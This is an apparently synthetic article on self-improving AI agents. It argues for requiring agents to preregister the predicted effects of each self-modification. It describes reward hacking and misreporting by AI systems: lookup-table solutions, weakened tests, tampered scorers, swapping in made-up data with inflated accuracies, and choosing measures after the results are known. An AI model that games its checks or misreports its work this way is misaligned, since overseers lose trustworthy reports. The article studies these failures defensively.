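# Requiring AI agents to preregister the intended effects of their own modifications

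## How agents modify themselves and how the changes are judged

A self-improving agent is an AI system that rewrites parts of itself, tests the new version and builds on the versions that score well. These parts are mostly text and ordinary code. The agent consists of a large language model and the software around it, called the harness. By itself, the model only turns text into more text. The harness writes the model's prompt, runs the commands the model produces, feeds the output back, stores notes during long jobs, and determines when the job is finished. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) expresses this as an equation: agentic LLM = LLM + harness.

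*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that when one model runs in several harnesses, its typical failures depend on the harness. In one harness it quits before testing its work, and in another it repeats a command that has already failed. The amount of text the model processes per solved task can differ tenfold between harnesses. Editing a harness is much cheaper than training a model. A self-modification is any change that an agent makes to its own prompts, tools, memory, code or weights (the model's internal parameters), or to those of its successor.

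### One turn of the loop

A self-improvement loop is the repeated cycle of proposing a self-modification, testing it, and keeping or reverting it. For example, a coding agent that repairs bugs might be tested on fifty old bug reports from open-source projects, each with a few unit tests, which are small programs that pass or fail depending on whether the repair works. The loop runs the agent on these tasks and records everything it does. A language model then reads the records of the failed runs and looks for a cause that could lie in the harness. Suppose it finds that the agent sometimes submits an empty answer, or changes only the project's test files instead of the faulty program. The agent then edits its own code, adding a function that rejects both kinds of answer and starts a new attempt, up to three attempts in total. The loop reruns the tasks with the edited agent. If the score has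 gone up, it keeps the edit as the starting point for the next cycle, and otherwise it restores the old code.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls the final decision on whether to keep a change the gate. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes "keep it if the score went up" as the near-universal rule, but some loops are stricter. *Self-Harness* (2026), in which a model edits its own harness while the model and the evaluator stay fixed, accepts an edit only if it raises the score on one set of tasks without lowering it on another. *RRSI* (2026) allows for a band of noise around the score. In one recorded case, its loop rejected an apparent improvement because the gain was within that band and required substantially more computation.

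### The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which coding agents rewrite themselves. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can supply such proofs in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each rewrite instead.

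It starts from one deliberately simple agent, a model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment) with one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. Each turn, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few working offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, its log on a task it failed and the official tests for that task, then describes one general improvement in the form of a user's feature request. The parent makes the requested change to its own code, producing a child. The retry function in the example above is one of the changes that led to the best agent of the run.

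The child first attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. A child that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive goes on to 200. Any child that works and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a poor version may lead to a good one later. The best agent's lineage included two versions that scored lower than their parents. Over 80 turns, the score rose from 20% to 50% on part of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real bug reports. It reached 23% when the loop kept no archive and always continued from the latest working version.

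In this design, the agent could not edit the instructions o1 used to diagnose failures, although they steered every change. The researchers had written these instructions for coding, and they worked badly in other domains. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work being tested, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent's initial instruction is a single line to modify any part of the codebase. It has access to earlier versions, their results and the number of turns remaining.

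Hyperagents worked on tasks beyond coding, including predicting whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper and writing the reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. On papers not used in the run, the median score for predicting acceptance rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an existing reviewer agent. The starting score of 0 somewhat exaggerates the improvement, since the first version failed only because it did not answer in the required format.

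| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and workflow for solving tasks | Agent may edit | Agent may edit |
| Procedure that proposes the next change | Diagnosis fixed; agent writes the code | Agent may edit |
| Rule for choosing a parent | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |
| Weights of the language model | Fixed | Fixed |

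### Why a higher score may mean little

Both systems depend on a score that the agent cannot edit. That score can vary even when the agent is unchanged, because a model picks its words partly at random and a small difference early in a run can change the rest of it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran twelve setups ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a setup's best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the model's sampling to its least random did not remove it. Newer agents are no more consistent. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark of making programs run faster, Hy4-Preview came first in every round and scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2% in three rounds.

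Averaging over many runs reduces this noise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a true gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs, and a gain of 1 point about 36. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost the Darwin Gödel Machine's builders about $350, so testing every candidate nine times would be expensive. The rise from 20% to 50% is far too large for noise of this size to explain, but many of the single steps along the way could be noise.

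A loop that keeps whatever scores higher will therefore keep some changes that do nothing or do harm. These changes are false positives, because the test shows an improvement where there is none. ZayxShawn counted them in loops where small Qwen models revised their own prompts for school-level questions. The loop scored each change on 40 questions, and ZayxShawn used a separate set of 120 to check whether the change had really helped. In a setting with no real improvement to find, which is close to a worst case by construction, the keep-if-better rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100% of them were false positives. When there was one large improvement to find, 30 to 42% of the accepted changes were false positives.

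Reusing the same tasks makes the problem worse, so researchers try to divide tasks by purpose. The agent may study its failures on training tasks. Scores on validation tasks determine which versions to keep. Researchers use held-out tasks only to measure the result. The division is often incomplete. In *Hyperagents*, paper review had all three kinds of task, but coding had no validation set, so the training score also guided the choice of parents.

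*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) analyzes how reusing tasks affects the score. The measured gain of a change is its true gain plus an error, whose typical size is √(*v*/*n*), where *n* is the number of tasks and *v* is the per-task variance of the difference between the old and new versions' results. In the paper's runs, *v* was between about 0.03 and 0.2, which gives an error of roughly 4 to 11 percentage points with 16 tasks and 1 to 3 with 256. A loop that picks the change with the highest measured gain is selecting partly for errors in that change's favor, so the measured gain tends to overstate the true gain. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The formula assumes fresh tasks. When tasks are reused, the errors that favored earlier winning changes also remain in the score that the loop reports.

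When Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, the final score on the reused tasks exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Loops that started from an already competent instruction did even worse. With 16 tasks, the reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two question sets, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. This is partly because good changes are scarce. After the first rewrite of a crude instruction, only 4 to 39% of further rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace.

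Hu and Tang did not study agents that write code, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's own figures show a milder form of the same thing. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller. It is unclear whether a stricter gate would fix this. ZayxShawn's gate, which requires strong statistical evidence before accepting a change, cut false positives to almost none. But Hu and Tang tested several strict rules, and none reliably beat keep-if-better over a whole run, partly because a strict gate also rejects real gains.

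In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a separate model identifies the cause of a failure, but only after seeing the failure. In Hyperagents, the program that makes a change also writes notes on how the change turned out, and later versions consult those notes. One note compares two versions of the paper reviewer. Version 55 was right on 63% of papers and version 64 on 61%, yet the note describes version 64 as having the best balance because version 55 rejected too many papers. That preference may be sound, but a full evaluation in this domain covers 100 papers, so the two versions may differ by only two papers, and the reason for the preference was written after both scores were known. A later note attributes a drop to 52% to an over-correction and sets a target of 62 to 64% for the next version. The rule for choosing parents does not use such targets.

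### Specification gaming

Besides luck, a high score can come from specification gaming, or reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a call center that rates its staff by calls finished per hour will find some of them hanging up on difficult customers. In software, Shah and Kathrotia describe automated searches that judged candidate programs on a few visible tests and ended up with lookup tables, which stored the right answer for each test input and failed completely on held-out inputs. Other agents have weakened the tests or copied the human-written fix from a project's version history.

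Repeating the same tasks does not expose an agent that relies on a lookup table of answers, since the table passes every time. Held-out tasks do expose it, but they would not expose an agent that had tampered with the scoring program, because the same program would score those tasks too. Partly for this reason, *Hyperagents* keeps the evaluator outside the part of the system that the agent can edit. The paper acknowledges that an agent could still game the training score even if the held-out tasks are hidden. *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports finding no sign of memorized answers in the logs and edits from its coding runs, though the agent did game its score in a side experiment on hallucination.

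Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which each step raises the score on a limited test but lowers the true score. A gate based only on the measured score would accept every update. The construction is mathematical and doesn't establish how often real loops behave this way, but it means that a long record of accepted improvements does little by itself to show that an agent has improved.

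Scientists have a related problem with their own results, and one remedy they have tried is preregistration, which means recording the hypotheses, measures and planned analysis in a fixed, dated form before the results exist. An agent that modifies itself might game its tests less if it had to record, before each change, what the change should do and how to measure success. A few systems already record such predictions, so this idea can be tested.

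## What it means to preregister a self-modification

Medicine made preregistration a general requirement before other fields did. In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members' journals would consider a clinical trial for publication only if the investigators had entered it in a public registry before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after July 1, 2005. Each entry had to give the hypothesis, the treatment, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome, which is the measurement that decides whether the treatment worked. Any reader can check the entry to detect outcome switching, as when investigators register deaths within a year as the primary outcome, find no difference, and then report a success on days spent in hospital without mentioning the change.

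Psychologists took up preregistration in the 2010s. *The Preregistration Revolution* (2018), by Brian Nosek and three colleagues, defines it as settling the research questions and the analysis plan before observing the outcomes. They worry that researchers mistake explanations they found in the data for predictions that the data have confirmed. Such an explanation may be true, but the data that suggested it cannot also test it. Researchers who preregister can still explore their data, as long as they label the results as exploration.

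Both statements concern whole studies. A self-improvement loop makes many small changes, so each self-modification needs its own preregistration, called a declaration. It contains the reason for the change, its predicted effects and the measure of success. Papers on self-improving agents call it a change manifest or an edit contract. For the retry function described earlier, which rejects empty answers and starts a new attempt, a declaration might read: "Tasks 7, 19 and 31 failed because the agent submitted nothing. With the function in place, all three should pass. Task 12 already runs close to its time limit and may fail. The change succeeds if at least two of the three tasks pass and no task other than 12 breaks."

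### Four conditions

A text counts as a declaration if the agent writes it before the result exists, it is specific enough that the result could prove it wrong, nobody can change it afterwards, and someone compares it with the result.

An agent can try out a change before submitting it, which complicates the timing of preregistration. *VERSE* (2026), a system that edits agent harnesses, instructs its editing model to run draft edits on two tasks it expects them to fix and on one task that already passes. The model then submits exactly the version it tried. This is sensible engineering, but a "prediction" about those three tasks, written at submission, would be a report of results already obtained. An agent that tried ten drafts and declared only the one that worked would have chosen it by its result before declaring anything. In such a system, the agent has to either write the declaration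 before the trial runs or list those runs in it.

A prediction that a modification will make the agent "more robust" cannot be proven wrong, because something will always look more robust afterwards. Naming the tasks the modification should fix helps only if the list is selective. An agent that lists every failing task will have predicted every real fix, so whoever scores the prediction has to count the listed tasks that were not fixed as well as those that were.

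Preregistrations vary in how well they are protected against later changes. A public registry keeps the dated entry outside the researchers' control. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) discloses that it uses "pre-registered" in a weaker sense. Before the runs, the researchers saved their design and criteria, with a timestamp, in their own version-control repository, not in a public registry, so outsiders have to trust the repository's owners. In a self-improvement loop, the protection depends largely on whether the agent can write to the place where its old declarations are stored.

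A wrong prediction has consequences only if it is compared with the outcome. A simple program can make the comparison by checking a list of task names against the new scores.

Self-improving agents produce plenty of other text about their changes, but most of it fails at least one of these conditions. *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) describes a loop in which a planning model writes a file called landscape.md each round, covering recurring failures and approaches not yet tried. This file is a plan that guides the search but doesn't predict the effect of any particular change. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent saves every change under a number and a short description, which creates a change log. The agent must also explain why it put a fix in, say, a tool rather than the prompt, but it could give the same rationale whatever the test showed.

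An approval request usually comes too late to be a declaration of intended effects. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement Under Human Governance* (2026) reports an experiment in which the system recommended each change for promotion only after it had the test results, and a human then decided whether to promote it.

An acceptance test is harder to distinguish from a declaration. *Veritas* (2026) describes a loop for improving software that writes checks on agents' work. The loop applies an edit and keeps it if the acceptance rule for the current phase holds. Like a declaration, this rule can be specific and fixed in advance, and the loop compares it with the outcome. But the same rule covers every edit in the phase and does not specify what each one should do, so an edit meant to repair one kind of failure can pass because something unrelated improved.

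### Agentic Harness Engineering

The loop that Lin, Liu and colleagues published in April 2026 is the clearest early example of the practice. One model, GPT-5.4, plays three roles. As the Code Agent, it makes two attempts at each of the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark. As the Agent Debugger, it reads the records of those attempts and reports why tasks failed. As the Evolve Agent, it edits the harness, which started with a single tool for running shell commands. The harness keeps prompts, tools, memory and other components in separate files, so every edit shows up as a change to particular files. Over ten rounds, the share of successful attempts rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

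Before making a change, the Evolve Agent must have evidence of a failure, a root cause, a fix aimed at that cause and a prediction of the effect. It then enters the change in a manifest with nine fields:

| Field | What the agent enters |
|---|---|
| id | A label for the change |
| type | New, improvement or rollback |
| description | What changed and why |
| files | The files it edited |
| failure_pattern | The class of failure the change addresses |
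| predicted_fixes | Names of tasks that should now pass |
| risk_tasks | Names of tasks that may now fail |
| constraint_level | The kind of component, such as a prompt or a tool |
| why_this_component | Why the fix belongs there |

Only the two lists of tasks can turn out wrong when the next scores arrive. After the first round, for example, the agent added 68 lines of general working rules to the system prompt and predicted that they would fix 14 tasks. It also gave the shell tool an adjustable time limit, which it predicted in the same manifest would fix 8. The new rules also fixed a database-recovery task that was not among the 14. If the agent had not declared its predictions in advance, it could have presented that fix as the purpose of the edit.

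Each round has six steps:

1. The loop runs the current harness on all the tasks.
2. It converts the records into a standard form.
3. From the second round on, it compares the previous manifest with the changes in task results, gives each edit a verdict and undoes the edits it rejects.
4. The Agent Debugger analyzes the successes and failures.
5. The Evolve Agent reads the analysis and the verdicts, makes new edits and writes a new manifest.
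6. The loop saves the edits and the manifest together in the version history.

The order matters because the Evolve Agent receives the verdict on its last predictions before it proposes anything new. The loop also tracks the best harness so far. As printed, that step compares the score of the harness just tested but saves the newly edited one, which has not yet run. This is probably an indexing error.

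The loop judges each edit separately by checking which of its predicted fixes and regressions appear among the tasks whose results changed. Each edit is also a separate entry in the version history, so the loop can undo one and keep the rest. But edits made in the same round are tested together. Before the fifth round, the agent had been deleting its own finished work while tidying up. It responded by adding a prompt rule against this and a guard in the shell tool that blocked such deletions. It predicted the same four fixes for both edits, so the task results could not show which one had worked. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, raises the same objection to agents that change several things at once and credit the gain to one of them.

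The Evolve Agent does not always remove an edit after a disappointing result. Its instructions let it keep the edit, refine it, or roll it back and try a different kind of component. When the score fell from 75.8% to 73.0% around the seventh round, the agent patched two of its earlier edits instead of removing them, and the score then reached its highest point.

The Evolve Agent can write only to the harness files and its new manifest. The results directory, the software that records the runs, the verifier that scores them and the model's settings are read-only. The agent may add to the original system prompt but not delete rules from it. Lin, Liu and colleagues chose these limits to stop the agent from disabling the verifier, swapping in another model or raising its score by using more computation. Past manifests are stored in the results directory, so the agent cannot revise an old prediction.

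Other systems have adopted the format. The manifest in *HarnessCompass* (2026) has the same nine fields, plus two optional ones for edits that respond to difficulties the working agent reported.

### TRIAGE

In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a loop called TRIAGE on the same design to find out what evolved harnesses contain. They ran it separately for eight programming languages and three models. Each run had three rounds on 20 bug-repair tasks, and they held out 50 more tasks per language.

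Each round, the editing agent outputs a single structured record with five fields: the evidence of failure, the root cause, the targeted fix, the predicted impact and the edits themselves. The predicted impact lists the tasks that should pass and, separately, the tasks at risk. In one C++ run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the editing agent found that 16 of 18 failures had the same cause. The repairs included changes to the project's test files, which conflicted with the grader's own changes to those files, so no tests ran and even correct repairs scored zero. The editing agent added a rule against changing test files, listed all 16 tasks as expected fixes and listed two others as at risk.

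The next round sorts the outcome into predicted fixes that appeared, predicted fixes that did not, expected regressions and unexpected regressions, then gives one verdict for the edits as a whole. In the C++ run, the verdict was "confirmed" because the score had risen from 10.0% to 62.5%, although most of the individual predictions had failed. This standard is lenient, since any round that raises the score could meet it, even if its declared reason was wrong.

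A separate formula determines which version becomes the best so far:

selection score = *s* − 2*ρ*

Here *s* is the new version's score on the 20 tasks, and *ρ* is the share of the tasks solved by the current best version that the new one fails. Suppose the best version solves 10 tasks, and a new version solves 12 but fails 2 of the original 10. The new version's selection score is 0.60 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.20, below the old version's 0.50, so the old version remains the best despite solving fewer tasks.

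The rollback rule is less strict. The loop allows the score to drop by up to 0.12, slightly more than two of the 20 tasks, because a single test is noisy. It goes back to the best version after two rounds without improvement, or immediately after a drop of 0.25 (five tasks). If no version ever matches the starting harness, the loop returns the starting harness.

These rules don't use the predictions. A broken task lowers the selection score by the same amount whether or not the agent had listed it as at risk. The predictions affect later edits only through the history of verdicts, which the agent reads before proposing its next edit. Reading that history should keep the agent from repeating failed ideas.

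### HarnessX

HarnessX, from June 2026, divides the work among four roles of one model. The Digester summarizes the records, the Planner surveys the failures, the Evolver writes candidate changes, and the Critic ranks them. A fixed program then makes the final decision. It checks that the manifest is complete and that any new code runs, and it rejects a candidate that makes the agent fail a task it had already solved.

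Every task gets two attempts, so the manifest can include finer predictions. It lists tasks that failed both attempts and should now pass at least one, tasks that passed one and should now pass both, and tasks at risk. A field called the attribution signature describes something that must appear in the record of the next run if the change took effect.

For example, in the tenth round of a run on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, the Evolver wrote a new tool because the agent's web tool had returned zero characters for every Wikipedia page. The new tool, WikiTextFetch, requests an article's text from Wikipedia's API. The manifest listed five tasks that should now pass at least once and two that should become reliable. The manifest's signature was at least one call to WikiTextFetch.

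If the score had risen without the agent ever calling the tool, the tool could not have caused the rise, and the declared explanation would be false even if every task on the list had passed. A task list alone cannot reveal this. But the signature confirms only that the agent used the tool, which doesn't prove that the tool helped. One call across 103 tasks would satisfy it, and *HarnessX* reports that a few of the tasks that newly passed after this edit passed by exploiting the format of the answer check. A stricter signature would require the tool to return text in each task it was supposed to fix. The manifest template recommends a signature but doesn't require one, and adding a sentence to a prompt rarely leaves such a clear trace.

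Wrong predictions can limit later edits in this system. If the loop has adopted one kind of edit in at least two of the last three rounds, and fewer than 40% of the predicted improvements appeared, the Critic's instructions bar further edits of that kind.

### Who chooses the measure

In all three systems, the designers chose a single score by which the loop judges every change. The agent therefore cannot switch outcomes, and preregistration adds only the prediction. Suppose a change has no effect, but six of 89 tasks go from failing to passing by luck. An agent that declared nothing beforehand can find something the six have in common and describe the change as a fix for it, and later rounds may then build on a false lesson. If the agent had to declare its prediction first, most of the six will probably be missing from its list, so the results won't support its explanation. The loop may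 still keep the useless change because the score went up.

In other loops, the measure varies from change to change. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that receive no official score while they work. Each agent has one harness for doing the task and another for checking the result. For each change, an editing model specifies an expected effect and a matching check for the next trial. In one case, the agent had treated a contact sheet as unavailable when it could have retrieved it. The editing model added an instruction for retrieving the sheet and a check on future claims that something is unavailable.

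That check did not exist before the change, so the editor had some freedom in choosing it. The design limits this freedom by applying the same temporary checks to the old and new versions and keeping the task requirements and acceptance rules fixed. The loop adopts a new working harness only if the comparing model chooses that harness's freshly generated output, regardless of which output comes first.

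*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement Under Human Governance* comes closer to preregistration in the scientific sense. Over seven cycles, an AI coding agent modified the validation software around itself. Before building each change, it recorded a hypothesis, the expected effects, the results that would refute the hypothesis and the conditions for undoing the change. In the fifth cycle, for example, it proposed a program to compare its reports with the files it had produced. The program was supposed to accept intact evidence and reject altered counts and unexpected files. The criteria in the other cycles were quite different, and there was no common score across cycles. If a hypothesis failed, the agent could not replace it within the same cycle. The event log used hashes, short codes that stop matching if someone edits an earlier entry.

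*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement Under Human Governance* describes an experiment in which a human approved four of a system's self-modifications, one failed, and two cycles ended without a proposal. It is encouraging that the failure stayed on the record, but one person designed the rules, ran the experiment and gave every approval. The paper also acknowledges that the system helped to write its own tests.

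An agent that chooses its own measure can choose an easy one. For the retry function, it could define success as submitting no empty answers, which the function would achieve by submitting any text at all. The agent would be gaming the test even though it named its measure in advance and reported it faithfully.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for requiring declarations has five premises:

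1. Part of the gaming in self-improvement loops comes from choosing the measure, or the story about what a change did, after seeing the result.
2. A specific declaration, made beforehand, removes that freedom.
3. Agents follow their declarations, or someone sees when they depart from them.
4. Agents predict the effects of their changes well enough for a wrong prediction to be informative.
5. The requirement does not worsen the gaming that remains, which exploits the declared measure itself.

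If all five hold, an agent that must declare its changes should game its tests less than one that need not.

There is reason to expect premise 1 to hold. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) concerns studies with agents as participants, where researchers can vary the prompt, the model, its randomness and how they interpret its answers, and another run costs almost nothing. A self-improving agent has similar opportunities. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, an agent that runs many tests and presents the one that clears a threshold is p-hacking, or searching through analyses until one looks significant, and typical systems keep no record of the discarded comparisons. But this doesn't show how often agents use such opportunities. If most gaming exploits a score that the designers fixed in advance, declarations will not affect most of it. If one measure applies to the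 whole loop, only the part of the premise about stories applies.

Premise 2 is nearly true by definition once a declaration meets the four conditions, though a loop can regain some freedom by selecting among several declarations. HarnessX considers up to four candidates per round, each with its own manifest. If a loop declares four changes, tests them all and reports only the most successful, it has still chosen its declaration after seeing the results, unless it keeps the other three on record.

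The "or" in premise 3 matters because a journal cannot force researchers to follow their registered plans, so registration works largely by making departures visible. Departures are easier to detect in a loop, where a program can compare lists of task names after every round with very little compute. But a measure written in ordinary language has to be interpreted, and the model that proposed the change may interpret it generously.

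A short calculation shows what premise 4 requires. Let *a* be the chance that a predicted fix appears if the agent has diagnosed the failure correctly, and *b* the chance that it appears by luck if the diagnosis is wrong. A missed prediction multiplies the odds in favor of the diagnosis by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, the factor is 1/9, so a miss is strong evidence against the diagnosis. With *a* = 0.3 and the same *b*, the factor is 0.78, so a miss is weak evidence. In that case, reverting every change with a missed prediction would discard many good changes, but ignoring the misses would make the declarations pointless. The strength of the evidence may differ between predicted fixes and predicted regressions, since Lin, Liu and colleagues found that their agent was better at foreseeing fixes. Preregistration still prevents an agent that predicts poorly from claiming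 afterwards to have foreseen effects it did not declare.

Premise 5 could fail in several ways. An agent that chooses its own measure may choose one it can easily satisfy. An agent that must name the tasks it will fix may write special cases for those tasks. The instructions in Agentic Harness Engineering forbid this, as well as reconstructing the tests from the records. Penalties for wrong predictions, like the 40% rule in HarnessX, may also push an agent toward trivial changes with predictable effects. But a declared mechanism gives a reviewer something to check besides the score. If WikiTextFetch was supposed to work by retrieving articles, a reviewer can look for correct answers in runs where the agent retrieved none.

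## Choosing the measure after seeing the result

An agent that edits itself usually also writes the account of what the edit achieved. Suppose a coding agent solves 20 of 50 bug reports and adds the retry function to solve more of them. Afterwards it again solves 20, though not the same 20: four tasks newly pass and four newly fail. The function has probably made no difference. The agent could still present it as a success in several ways, which have names from the study of human research:

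| Practice | What it means | How the agent might report its edit |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome switching | Reporting success on a measure other than the one named in advance, without saying so | The edit succeeded, because runs now finish 10% sooner |
| p-hacking | Trying analyses until one passes the test for success | The edit raised the score to 23 (on the fourth rerun) |
| Selective reporting | Reporting the favorable results and leaving out the rest | The edit fixed four tasks |
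| Hypothesizing after the results are known (HARKing) | Presenting an explanation found in the results as if it had been a prediction | The edit repairs date handling, since three of the four fixed tasks involve dates |

Outcome switching is the only one of the four that requires a measure named in advance. If the agent declared no measure, it can choose running time after seeing the results without contradicting anything it said, and nobody can tell that it did so. None of the four requires an intention to deceive. A model that summarizes a long log has to leave most of it out, and if it is told to report what the edit improved, it will tend to leave out the failures.

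### How often a useless edit succeeds

Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is at most 5%. The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least that large when the change has no effect. A useless edit therefore has a 5% chance of succeeding on any one measure. Suppose the agent records ten measures, such as tasks solved, running time, failed commands and amount of text used, and suppose they vary independently. The chance that the edit succeeds on at least one of them is

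1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

If the agent has to name one of the ten measures beforehand, the chance is 5% again. Real measures overlap, which usually lowers the 40%. But an agent can also split the tasks by language or difficulty, which gives it far more than ten measures to choose from.

Choosing the measure after seeing the result matters even if the agent doesn't always pick the best result. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) model a selector that reports the smallest of six p-values 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. By their formula, it would report a false success about 22% of the time.

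Most self-improvement loops use the keep-if-better rule instead of a 5% threshold. Under that rule, a useless edit has close to an even chance of raising any one score, so it would raise at least one of ten independent scores 99.9% of the time. Naming one score in advance lowers that chance only to about 50%. To lower it further, the declaration must also state how large an improvement counts. The sample declaration for the retry function did this by requiring at least two of three named tasks to pass. If each task had a 10% chance of passing by luck, a useless edit would meet that requirement 2.8% of the time.

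Choosing among measures is one of several choices a researcher can make after seeing the data. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated four such choices in experiments with no real effect and 20 people per group. A researcher who could choose between two related measures, or average them, got a significant result 9.5% of the time. Adding ten people per group when the first result was not significant gave 7.7%. Choosing whether and how to adjust for gender gave 11.7%, and running three conditions but choosing which to compare gave 12.6%. A researcher who could make all four choices got a false positive 61% of the time. This is more than the sum of the four separate rates, because each choice multiplies the number of analyses available under the others.

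An agent has similar freedoms. It can switch to a second score, rerun the tasks, break the results down by task type, or drop one of the versions it tested. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* lists others that human experiments lack, including how much computation a model may use, how many times it may retry, and whether a refused or garbled answer counts as a failure. The paper simulates 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull later estimates toward it. The versions differ in details such as the model family, the system prompt, and the treatment of extreme answers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present their agreement as a robustness check.

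The economist John Horton and colleagues see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds to run. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* replies that expense used to limit how many versions a researcher could try, and that preregistration can now provide that limit. When runs are cheap, a skeptic can also repeat the reported experiment on new data, which is a better test than any preregistration. But repeating only that experiment does not reveal how many other versions the researcher tried first, and self-improvement loops rarely have a large supply of new tasks.

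### What automated research systems select

These calculations show what an agent could do with its freedom. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined what agents actually do in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research from the idea to the finished paper. They invented a task that could not have been in the underlying models' training data, deciding whether a string of colored shapes obeys a hidden rule. They then tested for four faults separately.

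The first was choosing easy benchmarks. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets to test its own method on. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices evenly over five levels of difficulty when it saw only the datasets' names. When the list also gave the best previous score on each dataset, the share of choices from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47%. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were. Both systems chose before they had any results of their own, so a declaration would have recorded the easy datasets without preventing the choice.

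To test for data leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a method evaluated on the full test set without leakage should score at most about 80% or 70%. Neither system used the test data during training. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 replaced the supplied data with a sample or with made-up data, and in four of these it reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. Some of the papers did not mention the substitution. A declaration that named the dataset would have exposed the substitution if someone had compared the declared dataset with the one used.

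The test for metric misuse is the closest to outcome switching. The systems could report two equally valid kinds of accuracy, one giving more weight to strings with many shapes and the other to strings with many colors. Luo and colleagues added errors to the test labels that lowered one of the two more than the other. A system that chose by result would have reported the higher one. Agent Laboratory followed the order of the instructions. When the shape-weighted measure came first, it reported only that one in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower of the two. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in 22 of 40 runs. In 16 others it reported neither and used measures such as training loss instead. The researchers found no sign that either system chose its metric to make the result look better.

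The researchers found that both systems selected experiments after seeing the results. Each system has a scoring step that compares several finished experiments and picks the most promising. The researchers gave this step five experiments, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so the best experiment had the worst test score. The reversal would not affect a sound procedure, because test data used to choose an experiment can no longer serve as an independent final check.

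| Experiment the system picked | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each percentage comes from 200 trials, so luck cannot explain the shift. The designers had given the scoring step access to the test results, so the shift does not show that a model decided to cheat. Because the metric stayed the same throughout, naming it in advance would have changed nothing. Hiding the test scores until the end would have solved the problem.

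Such selection is hard to detect from the finished paper alone. When Luo and colleagues had a language model audit the systems' finished papers, it caught 32% of the cases of after-the-fact selection. When the model also had the logs and code, it caught 67%, with almost the same false alarm rate. Newer systems still produce unreliable papers. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports on a December 2026 assessment of 135 AI-generated papers, but integrity problems include more than selective reporting.

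### What coding agents report when asked for a finding

The clearest evidence of choosing measures by their results comes from Gunsilius and colleagues (November 2026). They simulated trials of a fictional employment program with 2,000 participants. Each dataset contained nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and self-rated health, measured 6 and 12 months after the program. The program had no effect on any of them. They told a coding agent that a team needed one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study, and encouraged it to explore the data. The agent could choose the outcome, the group of participants and the details of the regression.

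| Agent | Share of datasets with a significant finding | Number of independent measures that would give this rate if the agent always chose the best |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 76 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 15 |

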